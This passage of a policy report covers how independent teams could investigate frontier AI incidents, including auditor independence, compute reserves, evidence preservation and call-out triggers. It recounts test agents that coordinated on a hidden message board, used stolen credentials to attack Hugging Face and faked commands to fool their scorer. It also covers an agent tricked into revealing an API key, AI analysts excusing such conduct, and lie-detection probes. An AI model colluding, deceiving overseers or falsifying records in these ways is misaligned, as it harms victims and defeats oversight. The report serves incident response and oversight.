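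Brundage and colleagues consider a different situation, in which developers choose their auditors and negotiate each contract privately. They want auditors' pay not to depend on the result, and contract terms to be standard so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They accept that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect future work in return for a favourable finding, and call for progress by the end of 2026 on payment models that don't leave auditors financially dependent on the company. They also want auditors to keep audits strictly separate from consulting and to publish their conflicts of interest.

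The two sets of rules differ most on past audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* envisages continuing relationships, in which a serious incident can prompt a new review by the same auditor. The card industry's 2019 rules would disqualify that auditor and require a firm with no past relationship to the company. The card industry's principle is better for an emergency, because the developer's auditor may have approved the safeguard that failed. The auditor should hand over its files and answer questions, but someone else should lead the investigation.

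### A small pool with close ties to the developers

A strict ban on ties to developers might leave no qualified experts available. Many frontier AI experts hold shares in frontier AI companies, as Brundage and colleagues note, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. As a compromise, they propose that a lead auditor hold no direct stake in the company under audit and that everyone else on the team disclose their holdings. Recent employees could contribute as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead could act as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work, and suggest that leads sign their findings personally, which has improved results in financial auditing.

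Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that assess AI models and might gain from a larger market for audits. Some of the people who proposed the exceptions might therefore need them, though this doesn't make the compromise wrong.

Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15%, and there may not be that many. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors that also have clients outside frontier AI.

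The tie that worried METR most was its dependence on developers for access, which checks on shareholdings and fees would not reveal. METR charged OpenAI nothing, but it needs access to developers' internal models and to the non-public information about how developers use them that its *Progress Report* (2026) describes. If this dependence disqualified an investigator, METR could not investigate Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI.

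METR's position at Anthropic is harder still, because it has already assessed some of the company's work on risk and now has staff working inside the company. A rule modelled on the card industry's three-year ban could well exclude it from investigating Anthropic's next incident. A team that has worked beside a company's staff for months may be slow to conclude that they were careless, which favours exclusion. But the team also knows the systems already, and this kind of familiarity helped METR start work at OpenAI within hours.

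It would be reasonable to ban people only from leading investigations into safeguards they designed, tested or approved, and to allow no exceptions. An investigator with looser ties, including access or donated credits, would disclose them, and a second reader without such ties would check the draft against the evidence. That reader could come from a university or an ordinary forensic firm and would need less specialist knowledge than the lead.

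Changing who chooses the team would help more than further disclosure. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a system for routine checks of developers. Developers pay into a fund that the regulator distributes, verifiers rotate between companies, and no verifier may earn more than a set share of its income from one developer. In the final phase, the developer picks one verifier for each type of risk and the government assigns another. If their findings differ markedly, a review follows.

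Two full teams per incident would exhaust a small registry, but a host body could assign each team itself. A developer then couldn't punish a blunt report by choosing a gentler team next time. The developer could still withhold test access or a job offer, so assignment would reduce the pressure to soften reports without removing it.

ARI itself says that no healthy market for independent verifiers exists, and wants government examiners to do all the work at first and a share of it permanently. An emergency registry that followed this approach would list public institutes alongside private teams, including for incidents that no private team can investigate without a conflict of interest.

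### The investigators' own security

Investigators hold information that a developer guards closely, and a busy team may hold it for several developers at once. METR (2026) sorts its data into four levels, the most sensitive of which includes model architectures, training methods and companies' internal incidents. On 31 August, five days after its report on Hugging Face, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. It believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either, but regards both as near-misses.

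In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. An application built largely by AI was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently disabled the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and prompted one of the agents to reveal its API key, the credential that lets a program use a developer's models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 in model credits.

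METR was slow to notice because its ordinary work also uses a lot of compute and produces many odd error messages. The developer had donated the credits, so METR had no bill to check, and keys of this type had no spending limit.

In May hackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up passwords. At the time, a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer left a way into an internal database. The database was meant to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive output. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or read any non-public data.

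The March case shows why a registry should not vet only the named investigators. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, so a check on the people who did would have missed the problem. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certificate, a common form of security assurance. This type of assessment covers how an organisation has designed its controls as of a particular date, and can't show whether every researcher will follow them afterwards. The checks proposed in the table above therefore include testing by an outside firm as well as paperwork.

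In the May case, METR responded to a tip-off by shutting down nearly all its public services and cutting off internal access to sensitive data until it understood the attack. That was prudent, but a team that did the same during an investigation would have to stop work, so the host body needs a second team with the legal and technical means to take over the evidence.

METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems, added alerts for unusual use of its keys and paid its security consultant, Calif, to attack its defences. A registry could make measures like these a condition of listing. It should also require members to report breaches to the host body within days. METR alerted the developer whose credits were stolen, but the public learned of the March theft more than five months later, which is too long for a host body to wait.

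Reporting a breach shouldn't lead to automatic removal from the list, because that would give members a reason not to report. METR's record looks worse than that of an organisation that has disclosed nothing, but METR may well be safer.

The investigators' AI tools need vetting too. The March attacker got the key by asking an agent for it, and METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the Hugging Face transcripts. Text written by misbehaving agents could contain instructions that divert the tools reading it. The 2026 investigation reported no such case, but a diverted tool can do much less harm if it has no passwords and no internet connection.

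### Legislators' lists are for routine audits

Several US bills would create or rely on lists of outside assessors. California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, comes closest to a registry. It would require a state agency to enrol AI auditors, publish information about them and take complaints of misconduct. Enrolment is less demanding than vetting, and the bill covers routine audits of AI systems without creating an emergency rota.

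SB 813, also from California, began in 2025 as a plan for the attorney general to designate private bodies that would certify developers' safety practices. *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, links the bill to a framework for independent verification organisations (IVOs) that the legislature was advancing in 2026. IVOs would check developers regularly. Some of their staff might be good emergency investigators, but certification doesn't oblige them to be available when an incident occurs.

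Illinois SB 315 is a state law on frontier safety, like statutes in California and New York. ARI says all three require developers to publish safety frameworks, and criticizes them for not guaranteeing that the frameworks are any good. An investigator may learn from a published framework what the developer promised to do, but publishing one doesn't ensure that an investigator is available.

The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would go further. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its duties grow with the size of the developer and include independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. The bill would create a public registry of developers, not auditors. The very largest developers would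 keep a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment. That organisation would already know the company when something went wrong, but it might have to explain why it hadn't foreseen the problem, so it would be better suited to giving evidence than to leading the investigation.

The bill is far from becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. He thought Congress could combine it with related bills for a floor vote in December. According to Representative Lori Trahan's office, the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so a state that builds its own list of verifiers now may have to fit it into a federal scheme later.

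All four measures concern routine oversight or duties on developers, and would support emergency investigation at most as a by-product. ARI's blueprint comes closer to providing for it, because an incident report or a whistleblower could prompt a "for-cause" examination, and the government would keep the capacity to carry one out. Its main purpose, though, is to check whether a developer follows its safety framework. A team trained for that could probably investigate an incident, if someone also paid to keep the team ready.

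### Listing a team does not oblige it to come

International lists of teams to call on already exist for nuclear and medical emergencies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), in which governments register specialist teams and equipment for radiation emergencies. The Assistance Convention, a 1986 treaty, requires a government that receives a request to decide promptly whether it can help and to announce its decision, but the government may decline.

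The World Health Organization (WHO) checks emergency medical teams against minimum standards and classifies them by the care they can provide. A Type 1 team treats outpatients, a Type 2 team can also perform surgery and admit patients, and a Type 3 team provides the more complex care of a referral hospital. Classification doesn't commit a team to a particular emergency. After a disaster, the affected country decides which teams to accept, and each team decides whether it can go.

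Both lists still save time, because the country asking for help knows whom to approach and what they can do. An AI registry could grade teams as WHO does. Some teams could be listed to preserve evidence and make a first assessment, and others to run a frontier model and carry out a full investigation. With a single pass mark, the host body would have to either turn away useful small teams or list them for work they can't do.

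If listing alone doesn't oblige a team to deploy, a contract has to do so. The payment card industry requires investigators to stay ready to remain on its list, but they have to start work on site only after signing a contract with the breached company. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve contracts its providers in advance. A sensible AI registry would have two levels of commitment. Every listed team would have to say within hours whether it could come, as governments must reply promptly to requests under the Assistance Convention, and teams on a paid retainer would also have to come. A quick refusal would still help, because the host body could call the next team the same day.

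### How many teams to sign up

Suppose that six incidents a year need an outside investigation, and that each occupies one team for six weeks, halfway between the four weeks that METR's work at OpenAI took and the eight initially planned at Anthropic. That is 36 team-weeks of work a year, enough to keep an average of 0.69 teams busy (36/52). On paper, a single team could handle all six investigations and be free for almost a third of the year.

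The trouble is that incidents overlap. If they arrive independently of one another and each gets a team at once, the number of busy teams follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting events that occur at random. The chance that exactly *k* teams are busy is

e^(−0.69) × 0.69^k / k!

The probabilities that zero, one or two teams are busy are then 50%, 35% and 12%. About 15% of new incidents would therefore occur while at least two teams are busy, and about 3% while at least three are. With only two teams, some incidents would have to wait, and the backlog would raise the 15% to about 18% under standard queueing assumptions.

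The weak assumption is that incidents occur independently. One faulty test environment can affect several models, several developers can share software, and one company's disclosure can prompt others to search their own records, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Suppose the same six incidents arrive as three pairs, with both incidents in a pair starting together and lasting exactly six weeks. The average load is still 0.69 teams, but the chance that no team is free is much higher.

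| Teams in the pool | All busy when a new incident arrives, if incidents are independent | All busy, if incidents come in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 2 | 15% | 29% |
| 3 | 3% | 17% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 5% |

With three teams, pairing makes a shortage about five times as likely. Real clusters could be larger than two. Investigations in a cluster may take longer, because the teams would need to compare evidence and might be waiting for the same engineers at one developer.

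Six incidents a year is a guess. Most of the cases that developers disclosed in 2026 presumably didn't need a six-week investigation. If twelve a year needed one, and they arrived independently, 40% of new incidents would arrive when at least two teams were already busy, and 16% when at least three were.

Only teams allowed to investigate the developer involved count towards the pool. Four eligible teams would keep the chance of a shortage at about 5%, even when six incidents a year come in pairs. If conflicts of interest rule out a third of the registry for any given developer, the host body has to sign up six teams to have four it can send. No two of those teams can depend on the same people.

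## Reserving secure compute, models and evidence storage

Investigators can arrive within hours and still lose days waiting for computers. When METR's team first visited OpenAI in July 2026, it could put at most 40 million tokens a minute through the company's model. A token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average. At the team's request, OpenAI raised this rate limit to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third, which METR found very helpful. A standby scheme could set the rate limit, the models investigators may use and the place where they keep evidence before an incident happens.

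### What investigators use computers for

The most immediate job is reading transcripts. Many in the Hugging Face case were millions of tokens long, though METR did not publish exact lengths. If the average were 5 million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read one, so AI agents have to do most of the reading.

Assume also that the agents go through all 1,300 transcripts 20 times, looking for something different each time:

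1,300 × 5 million × 20 = 130 billion tokens

| Visit | Rate limit (tokens a minute) | Time to read 130 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First, from 29 July | 40 million | 54 hours |
| Second, from 5 August | 180 million | 12 hours |
| Third, from 15 August | 400 million | 5.4 hours |

The first visit lasted just under 52 hours, which was too short to finish 20 readings of the full set at the original limit, even if the investigators had used every minute. But they had only about 285 transcripts at that point, which would have taken 12 hours on the same assumptions. Real work is also slower than the table shows, because people stop to look at the results and then change the question.

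Matching these speeds would take a lot of reserved hardware. If a server with eight AI chips can read 50,000 tokens a second, twenty such servers would finish the job in about 36 hours, and it would take more than 130 to match OpenAI's highest limit. Actual speeds depend heavily on the model and the length of the text, so the scheme's organisers should measure them before contracting for a set number of machines.

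Investigators need the developer's permission before they use a particular model to read its records. The machines they use should have no internet connection, because the records may contain trade secrets and working passwords. One of OpenAI's agents found valid Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board, where any later reader could have copied them.

Investigators may also want to rerun the model involved to see whether it does the same thing again. Its behaviour varies between runs, so a single run proves little. If a model takes a dangerous step in 1 run out of 100, investigators need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

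The reserved machines must have enough memory to hold the model. Developers don't publish the sizes of their frontier models, but one with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes, nearly twice the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. The developer's software must also work on the reserved chips. Google runs Gemini on chips of its own design, so a reserve of only Nvidia machines might need a lot of engineering to run a Gemini model.

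Rerunning a model that has already escaped its limits requires the strictest isolation. The agents at OpenAI found one another through the store they installed software from, so an investigators' cluster should hold its own copy of the software the agents need and have no link to a shared store. It should also include a working replica of the original environment, with dummy versions of any outside services, because an agent running alone, with no message board to join, might never have attacked anyone. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% soon joined the attack.

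To test what caused the behaviour, investigators change one detail and compare the results, as Anthropic did with its own models. If clearer instructions would reduce the share of runs with an attack from 20% to 10%, investigators would need about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need another set of runs for each further detail they tested. Starting each run shortly before the critical decision saves much of the computing. The developer would have to let investigators change prompts and tools, and also run earlier checkpoints if they wanted to know when in training the behaviour appeared.

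### The developer's machines or someone else's

The developer's systems are usually the fastest place to work, because the weights, records and software are already there. They are also the least independent, because the developer can watch what investigators ask, slow them down or end their access. OpenAI decided how fast the investigators could read, and it had locked away the model they most needed to test.

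An independent cluster avoids this but creates a security problem. The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA single out copied weights and unmonitored runs as dangers when an agent tries to persist, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Investigators would have to copy the weights to move the model, so the cluster's operator would need to monitor every run. The weights are a developer's most valuable asset, and it could reasonably refuse to send them to a site it had never inspected. The inspection and a trial transfer with a harmless model are much easier to arrange before an incident.

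A sealed section of the developer's data centre may be a workable compromise. The developer would provide the machines and load the weights, while the investigators held the only administrator accounts and sent their logs to storage outside the company's control. The developer could still switch off the power, but would find it harder to change a result unnoticed. A smaller independent cluster could then repeat the most important analyses. Nobody appears to have tried this arrangement in a frontier AI incident, and the developer would probably insist on some monitoring of its own.

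### When AI models analyse the evidence

METR's analysts were agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They often managed large groups of sub-agents, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages, only part of which the investigators could check. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

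The results also depended on how the investigators framed a search. In one search, at least 20% of agents appeared interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave a figure of about 50%. The search that found 96 transcripts with faked commands missed the agent that had set up the message board, which had also faked commands. Counts like these are best treated as rough estimates, and a report should give the wording of the search beside each one.

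GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, since it ran about 5% of the agents involved. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description to a private Hugging Face project. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst reviewing the case suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the action.

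METR did not catch its AI analysts lying, but it was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. It also worried that transcripts of agents helping one another break rules might encourage the analysts to do the same. METR did not compare the analysts with a model from another developer, so it is hard to know whether they read the transcripts charitably because they were related to the agents or because AI models generally tend to accept a text's framing. An outside model would guard against the first cause but might do little about the second.

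The federal agencies advise cross-checking with an outside model, but OpenAI is unlikely to let a rival's online service process its agents' raw reasoning. The outside model would have to run where the evidence is, so the obvious fallback is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and no provider can withdraw in the middle of an investigation. To save time, investigators could cross-check only the passages that support their main conclusions and a random sample of the rest.

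An open-weight model needs checking too. It may be less capable than the developer's best model and so miss more. It may also be less independent than it appears, because its makers may have trained it partly on the outputs of the model under investigation. Investigators could test each candidate beforehand by hiding known episodes of misbehavior in old transcripts and counting how many it finds. Even if it found all of 60 hidden episodes, its true miss rate could be as high as about 5%. For subtle deception, the quality of the test depends on the skill of the people who invent the episodes.

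Safety filters that block requests about malicious code may also block an investigator quoting that code. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without hacking filters and another that METR describes as "rail-free". A call-out agreement could authorize named investigators to use such versions immediately. Because an unfiltered model can be a powerful hacking tool, it should run on isolated machines that record everything it does.

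### Whether more data can replace access to the model

Developers may offer investigators more records instead of access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested when this substitution works. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to audit other models. They varied the number of responses available to each probe, the probe's size, and its level of access to the audited model. At the lowest level, a probe received only the model's answers. Higher levels added the model's confidence scores and then the intermediate numbers computed in its hidden layers. They ran each combination 64 times.

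In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people on average. The task used 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) trained for this purpose. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap between the groups is a property of the answers, so an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them.

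More data could not replace access when the probe had to detect a dishonest developer. In this test, the developer of a small classifier sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. A probe's score was the chance that it would rank a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's final answer, the probe's score stayed at about 0.5 however much data or computing it had. Adding the model's confidence score raised this by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by a further 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05.

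Lie detection fell in between. The transcripts came from four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Probes without hidden layers scored 0.90 when trained on 3,000 transcripts, slightly worse than the 0.92 that probes with one hidden layer reached with 100. With 3,000 transcripts, the probes with one hidden layer scored 0.98. Deeper layers added almost nothing on average. For one of the four models, Mistral, they kept helping, and more data could make up for missing layers.

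These results could help in negotiations, because a developer that won't release its weights might agree to supply one layer's activations (the numbers that the layer produces) for a selected set of transcripts. The manipulation task also suggests that investigators who have to ask the developer to rerun a model may be unable to tell from the answers alone whether the company used the right input, or even the right model. Goyal and colleagues think that activations from several layers are harder to fake, though an auditor still needs a good probe and many samples to catch a forgery.

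In the study, "compute" means the size of the probe, which had at most 200,000 adjustable numbers, so the results do not show that investigators need little computing power. To obtain the hidden layers, investigators have to run the frontier model itself, which is vastly larger than the probe. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five numbers as input, so their exact scores are a poor guide to a frontier system, although the logic of those tasks is more applicable.

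The lie-detection probes also worked poorly on unfamiliar lies. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training but only 0.67 on other kinds. Their scores for two models were close to guessing on one of these kinds, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one. More training data often slightly lowered scores on the other kinds, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the training lies. Serious incidents are likely to involve behaviour that nobody has collected examples of, so it is safer to use a probe prepared in advance to find passages for people to read than to treat its results as proof that a model lied.

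A similar limit applied outside the laboratory in the Hugging Face case, where METR could not tell from transcripts, however many it received, what OpenAI's main model would have done with different instructions. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), which Goyal and colleagues cite, reports that a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team with ordinary query access did not. Investigators who need to know why a system behaved as it did should press for access to the model itself.

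### What to preserve in the first hours

This analysis is impossible if the evidence is gone. Wityak, the investigator who described missing logs, told Help Net Security that firewall records of outbound connections are often the first to disappear. Some evidence exists only in a computer's memory, and every action on that machine may overwrite it. Evidence on a temporary machine running an agent can be lost the same way, and the operator may be in a hurry to shut the machine down.

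OpenAI's records had gaps of this sort. Most of METR's transcripts lacked a small amount of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' working environments had wiped recent history. The agents could also edit log files inside those environments. These edits did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately, but the agents still faked some commands and results. Investigators therefore need records from the systems that the agents contacted. In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder similarly advises companies to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to keep independent logs out of its reach.

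The table gives a proposed order of work for the containment team, starting with the evidence likely to be lost soonest. The order is based on these experiences and the agencies' October advice, and is not an established standard.

| Evidence | How it may disappear | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of running machines | Shutdown, a reset or further use | Take a snapshot before shutdown, unless the agent is still doing harm |
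| Firewall and connection logs | Automatic deletion | Suspend deletion and copy them |
| Message boards and shared files | Editing by agents | Make a read-only copy and look for other channels |
| Transcripts, reasoning and rejected actions | Resets, tampering or early cut-offs | Copy them from a recorder outside the agents' reach |
| Prompts, settings, tools and test environment | Updates or rebuilding | Save the exact versions together |
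| Weights and checkpoints | Routine clean-up or further training | Suspend deletion and encrypt a copy |
| Logs at affected companies | Expiry before the company learns of the incident | Notify the company and ask it to preserve them |

The search for other channels matters because OpenAI's agents exchanged files on an outside service and through Hugging Face datasets, as well as using their main message board. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through its software store, but the estimate does not cover communication elsewhere.

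Retention periods have to allow for late discovery. Under a US federal baseline, logs stay searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). CISA wrote the guidance for federal civilian agencies and encourages other organisations to use it as a benchmark. Six months would have been long enough for Google's slow confirmation of its breach, but 90 days would not have been. The six-month period would also have covered the invented police tip, which TechRadar says went undetected for 72 days.

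Some investigations need older material. If somebody has poisoned a model's training data, the tampering may, according to Legal 500, predate the first odd behaviour by weeks or months. Investigators would want earlier checkpoints and the training data itself. Twenty checkpoints of the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example would fill 40 terabytes, which is not much for a data centre. Preventing automatic clean-up from deleting them is probably harder.

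A long retention period doesn't guarantee useful logs. CISA warns that a log may not help investigators if it arrives late, lacks important details, has unreliable timestamps or is kept only as a summary. Evidence storage should also be immutable, meaning that nobody can change a record once it is saved.

To establish a chain of custody, the person who copies a file can calculate its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The host body, which would keep the registry and send out the teams, should receive the hash at once. Investigators then work on copies, and the storage system records each time someone opens the original. CISA treats AI outputs as derived data, not authoritative records of events, so the thousand pages from an AI analyst belong in a separate folder from the transcripts. A hash can't show what the developer left out before it made the copy,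 so investigators also need completeness tests, such as METR's tracing of messages to their authors.

Keeping everything is risky because prompts and tool records may contain customers' personal data or a victim's secrets. MeriTalk reported that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop identified a tension between preserving such records and protecting the data in them. Lawyers in the National Law Review recommend that companies reconcile the agencies' advice with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident. A company could do this by encrypting the full record immediately and giving investigators access to sensitive parts only when they need them.

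Participants at the workshop, which drew more than 400 people, identified several other forensic gaps. Ordinary monitoring of networks and computers may not detect a prompt injection, a change in a model's behaviour or an unauthorised action by an agent. ExecutiveGov reports that participants wanted records of an AI system's reasoning and common formats for documenting incidents. They also noted that cloud companies, resellers and model providers may each hold part of the technical record, and called for contracts that require them to supply evidence. These are opinions, not measurements, but the Hugging Face incident two months later supported several of them.

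A standby scheme could specify the minimum records and file formats in its call-out agreements without waiting for NIST's planned work on logging and forensic evidence. A developer could supply a sample every few months to show that it can produce the required records.

### Pledging computers before an emergency

The United States has pooled computers in a crisis before. In March 2020, the White House, the Department of Energy and IBM launched the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium. National laboratories, universities and technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, volunteered time on their machines, and the consortium eventually had more than 40 members. Researchers applied through a single website. Expert reviewers assessed the proposals, and the consortium matched the successful ones with suitable computers, generally within days, whereas ordinary competitions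 for supercomputer time can take months.

The founders formed the consortium after the emergency had begun, and it depended on members' willingness to donate. In October 2021, the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, published a blueprint for a National Strategic Computing Reserve, a standing coalition of computer owners and experts. A small office would maintain agreements with them between emergencies and mobilise them when needed. The blueprint does not appear to have led to an operating reserve. The council could recommend one, but Congress would have had to fund it.

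| | COVID-19 consortium | Proposed computing reserve | What an AI incident reserve would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Voluntary donations during the crisis | Agreements made in advance | A contract for a minimum capacity |
| Speed | Generally days from proposal to allocation | Rapid mobilisation | Hours for reading, perhaps days for a full rerun |
| Confidentiality | Mostly open scientific research | Would depend on the emergency | Isolation suitable for weights and private records |
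| Outcome | Supported about 100 projects | No operating reserve apparent | Not yet tried |

The Covid computing consortium is good evidence that owners of large computers will share them in an emergency, and that one office can match users to machines quickly. It is weaker evidence for AI incidents, because investigators need a machine that can already hold the model and keep it isolated, whereas a Covid researcher could start on any suitable machine that was free. A wait of a few days would also use up much of the time standby capacity is meant to save. Reserved machines could do other work between incidents if the owner had agreed to clear them within hours and had practised doing so. The price would depend on how quickly the owner had to clear them.

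Some of the companies best able to provide such machines have a stake in the result. Google develops its own frontier models and, like Amazon, has invested in Anthropic, while Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. The list of compute providers should therefore record each provider's ties to developers, as the list of investigators would, and the reserve needs at least two providers so that it can avoid one with a conflict of interest.

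## Activating the capacity: triggers, time limits and drills

Paying for a team and a cluster achieves little if nobody has the right to activate them. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in four days before OpenAI recognised its own agents as the likely attackers. During those four days, only the victim could have called for help, and a scheme open only to developers would have excluded it.

### Who may issue a call-out

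The simplest call-out comes from the developer, which holds most of the evidence and agrees to share it when it calls for help. But the developer also has reasons to wait. Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, points out that the developer has the fastest access to the technical evidence but also strong financial and reputational reasons to settle on an explanation early.

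A victim can open its own logs to investigators without asking the developer, so the host body could send a cyber forensic team at once. Often the victim won't know whose agent attacked it, in which case the host body could pass traces of the attack to every developer in the scheme and ask each to check its own systems within a day. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to set up channels for receiving reports from affected outsiders, which the host body could use to send this request.

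The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarizes a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. Participants said that government AI safety institutes have the technical skill but no enforcement powers, while regulators with such powers lack the skill to use them well. A registry could fill that gap by letting the regulator order an investigation and have a listed team carry it out.

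The host body itself might want to act on an employee's tip or a pattern across several small reports, but it could do so only if developers had accepted this in their call-out agreements.

It seems sensible to let any of these four request a quick remote assessment, but to let only the host body or a regulator order a full investigation against the developer's wishes. A developer that called for help should not be able to cancel the response once the findings become uncomfortable.

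### Waiting for proven harm

The narrowest trigger is harm that has already happened. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, comes close to this. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law recognises four kinds:

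- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The fourth kind excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

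According to Goyal and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting. No deaths or injuries are known, and the damage appears to be far below $1 billion. Only the fourth kind of reportable incident leaves room for argument. Some agents faked parts of their transcripts, and OpenAI was running the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the agents were trying to fool the test's scorer, and it is debatable whether that showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer that has to settle such a question about itself will probably decide that it doesn't have to report.

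A standby scheme that used SB 53's definition would not have activated during the best-documented AI incident of the year. The definition is a poor guide to when investigators should start, even if legislators had good reasons to limit a legal reporting duty to the worst cases.

### A breached safety claim

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a trigger that doesn't require harm to have occurred. Before releasing a frontier system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakened one of the claims would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovery.

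Suppose a developer has claimed that its model can't meaningfully help a technically skilled person with no cybersecurity expertise to intercept and alter communications within critical infrastructure. The developer then finds someone using the model for coaching on such an attack against an electricity substation. The claim no longer holds, so the developer reports the case, whether or not the attack caused a power cut.

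Checking an event against a written claim is faster and easier because the developer did much of the thinking beforehand. Ortega compares this with the OECD's definition, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. An engineer on night duty may have no idea whether a flood of traffic aimed at a water plant meets that test.

The 24-hour limit has precedents too. Ortega reports that US nuclear plants must notify their regulator within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity, and that laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours when a genetically engineered organism escapes containment. But a 24-hour rule would have saved little time in the Hugging Face attack, because the limit runs from discovery and OpenAI disclosed its part a day after recognising it.

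Ortega acknowledges that a developer could reduce its reporting duties by making fewer claims, and suggests that the agency check each case for a minimum set of broad claims. Ortega does not specify how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim. This matters because users keep finding new ways around models' safeguards, and on a strict reading each one might qualify.

A larger gap for a standby scheme is that the proposal covers only publicly released systems, while an unreleased model ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Ortega says developers could in principle write such cases for internal use as well. A standby scheme needs this extension because so many of the 2026 incidents happened during testing.

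### Near-misses

A near-miss trigger goes further and starts work when an event could foreseeably have led to an incident but didn't. Nuclear regulation already works this way. In one of Ortega's examples, a Connecticut utility had to notify the regulator in 2024 because a secondary containment building had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of an imminent meltdown.

The table applies the three triggers to cases from 2026. The safety claims in it are hypothetical.

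| Trigger | Attack on Hugging Face | Mythos 5's approach to a code maintainer | Invented tip to Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven harm | Met by 13 July, when Hugging Face cut the agents off | Not met, since the UK institute found no harm | Probably not met, since police treated the tip as spam |
| Breached safety claim | Met on 8 July, if OpenAI had claimed that test agents could not communicate | Met, if Anthropic had claimed that the model would not deceive outsiders | Met, on the same claim |
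| Near-miss | Met in May, when agents were using message boards during training | Met | Met |

In the Hugging Face case, the earliest date a response could have started varies by about two months depending on the trigger. METR dates the first message on the main board to the evening of 8 July and the start of the attack to 11 July. Investigating the board on 9 July might have prevented the attack.

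These dates all depend on somebody noticing the event at once, but OpenAI didn't recognise its agents' role until 20 July. A sensitive trigger is of little use without equally sensitive monitoring. More than 50 agents had joined the board within a few hours of its first message, so some of the monitoring and the first response will have to be automatic. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

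### Weighing false alarms against late starts

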